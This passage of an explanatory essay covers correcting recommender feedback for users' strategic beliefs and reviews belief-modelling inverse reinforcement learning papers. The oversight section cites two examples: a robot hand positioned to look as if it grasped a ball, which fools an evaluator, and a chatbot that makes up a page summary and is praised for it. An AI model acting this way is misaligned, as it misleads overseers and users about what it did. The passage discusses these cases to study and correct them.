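*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* notes that algorithms may misinterpret strategic behaviour and become less accurate as a result. A company that deleted the affected feedback to avoid this would lose evidence of what people want from the feed as a whole.

Naive users' likes show whether they enjoy the present video but not how many more like it they want, because they don't consider this when they press the button. The strategic cat user does, so a company that knows this user expects ten more videos and that the like itself is worth 0.5 can infer from the 38% like rate that each further cat video is worth −0.1. This means the video was good, but the user would still rather not have many more.

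The same applies to the listener who hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. A service that deleted the rating would lose a clear request for punk. If the service instead treated the rating as a sign that the listener liked the song, it might play the song again. To use the rating correctly, the service would need information about what the listener expected the thumbs-up to do.

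Deletion would also affect some users more than others. If frequent users are more aware of the algorithm, as in the first Facebook study, a platform that kept only naive feedback could fit its recommendations to its least frequent users.

But correcting feedback for a belief that didn't affect it can be worse than not correcting it. Suppose a company assumes that everyone expects ten more cat videos. Someone who dislikes the video and doesn't think ahead also has a like rate of 38%, so the company would add 1.0 to their V of −0.5 and wrongly conclude that they enjoyed it. It would be safer to measure beliefs in a random sample first, and to correct only the feedback of groups whose behaviour changes when their beliefs do.

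### Methods that model beliefs

Engineers already infer preferences from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But a driver who avoids a bridge because they wrongly expect a queue can look like one who dislikes bridges. To tell the two drivers apart, a model would need some information about what they expect.

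Some methods estimate beliefs and preferences together. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a person may choose an action because they value its results highly or because they are too optimistic about what it will do. Their method starts with an assumption about how accurate the person's beliefs are, and researchers can make that assumption stronger or weaker. The method performed well in simulated control tasks.

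Assuming that a person's beliefs are accurate is reasonable for an expert, but less so for someone using a feed. In the cat example, if the company strongly assumed accuracy, the method's estimate for the like would move towards −0.4. Behaviour alone could not correct this, so the company's assumption would largely determine the answer.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, also infer both goals and a flawed understanding of the world. They tested their method on simulated agents in a "catching fireflies" task, which neuroscientists use to study animals, and recovered the goals and beliefs the agents had been given. These agents always chose the best action based on their beliefs. Real users also have habits and conflicting desires, so the method might attribute mistakes to false beliefs when they have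 other causes.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what an evaluator believes an AI system did and attributing their feedback to that. In one example, a robot hand is in front of a ball without holding it, but the evaluator thinks it has grasped the ball and gives positive feedback. A system trained this way would learn that people want it to grasp the ball, instead of learning to hold its hand in a misleading position.

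Users of chat assistants can make the same kind of mistake. Someone may praise a summary because they think the chatbot read the web page, when it made the summary up. If the developer knew this, it could count the praise as evidence that the user wants accurate summaries of real pages.

The robot evaluator is wrong about what the AI has already done, while a dynamics belief is about what the AI will do next. A similar correction could still work for feeds by attributing a missing like to the user's expectation of getting ten cat videos. The 2025 proposal is theoretical, and its belief models don't have to be exact, but a company would still need evidence of what its users believe.

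None of these papers reports a test on a deployed feed or chat assistant. Reddy and colleagues came closest to ordinary use, with 12 people playing a video game. The music-player experiment was larger, but it didn't estimate individual beliefs or preferences. A useful next step would be to repeat it with a recommender that really responds to likes, and to ask listeners beforehand how many similar songs they expect to get for each like.
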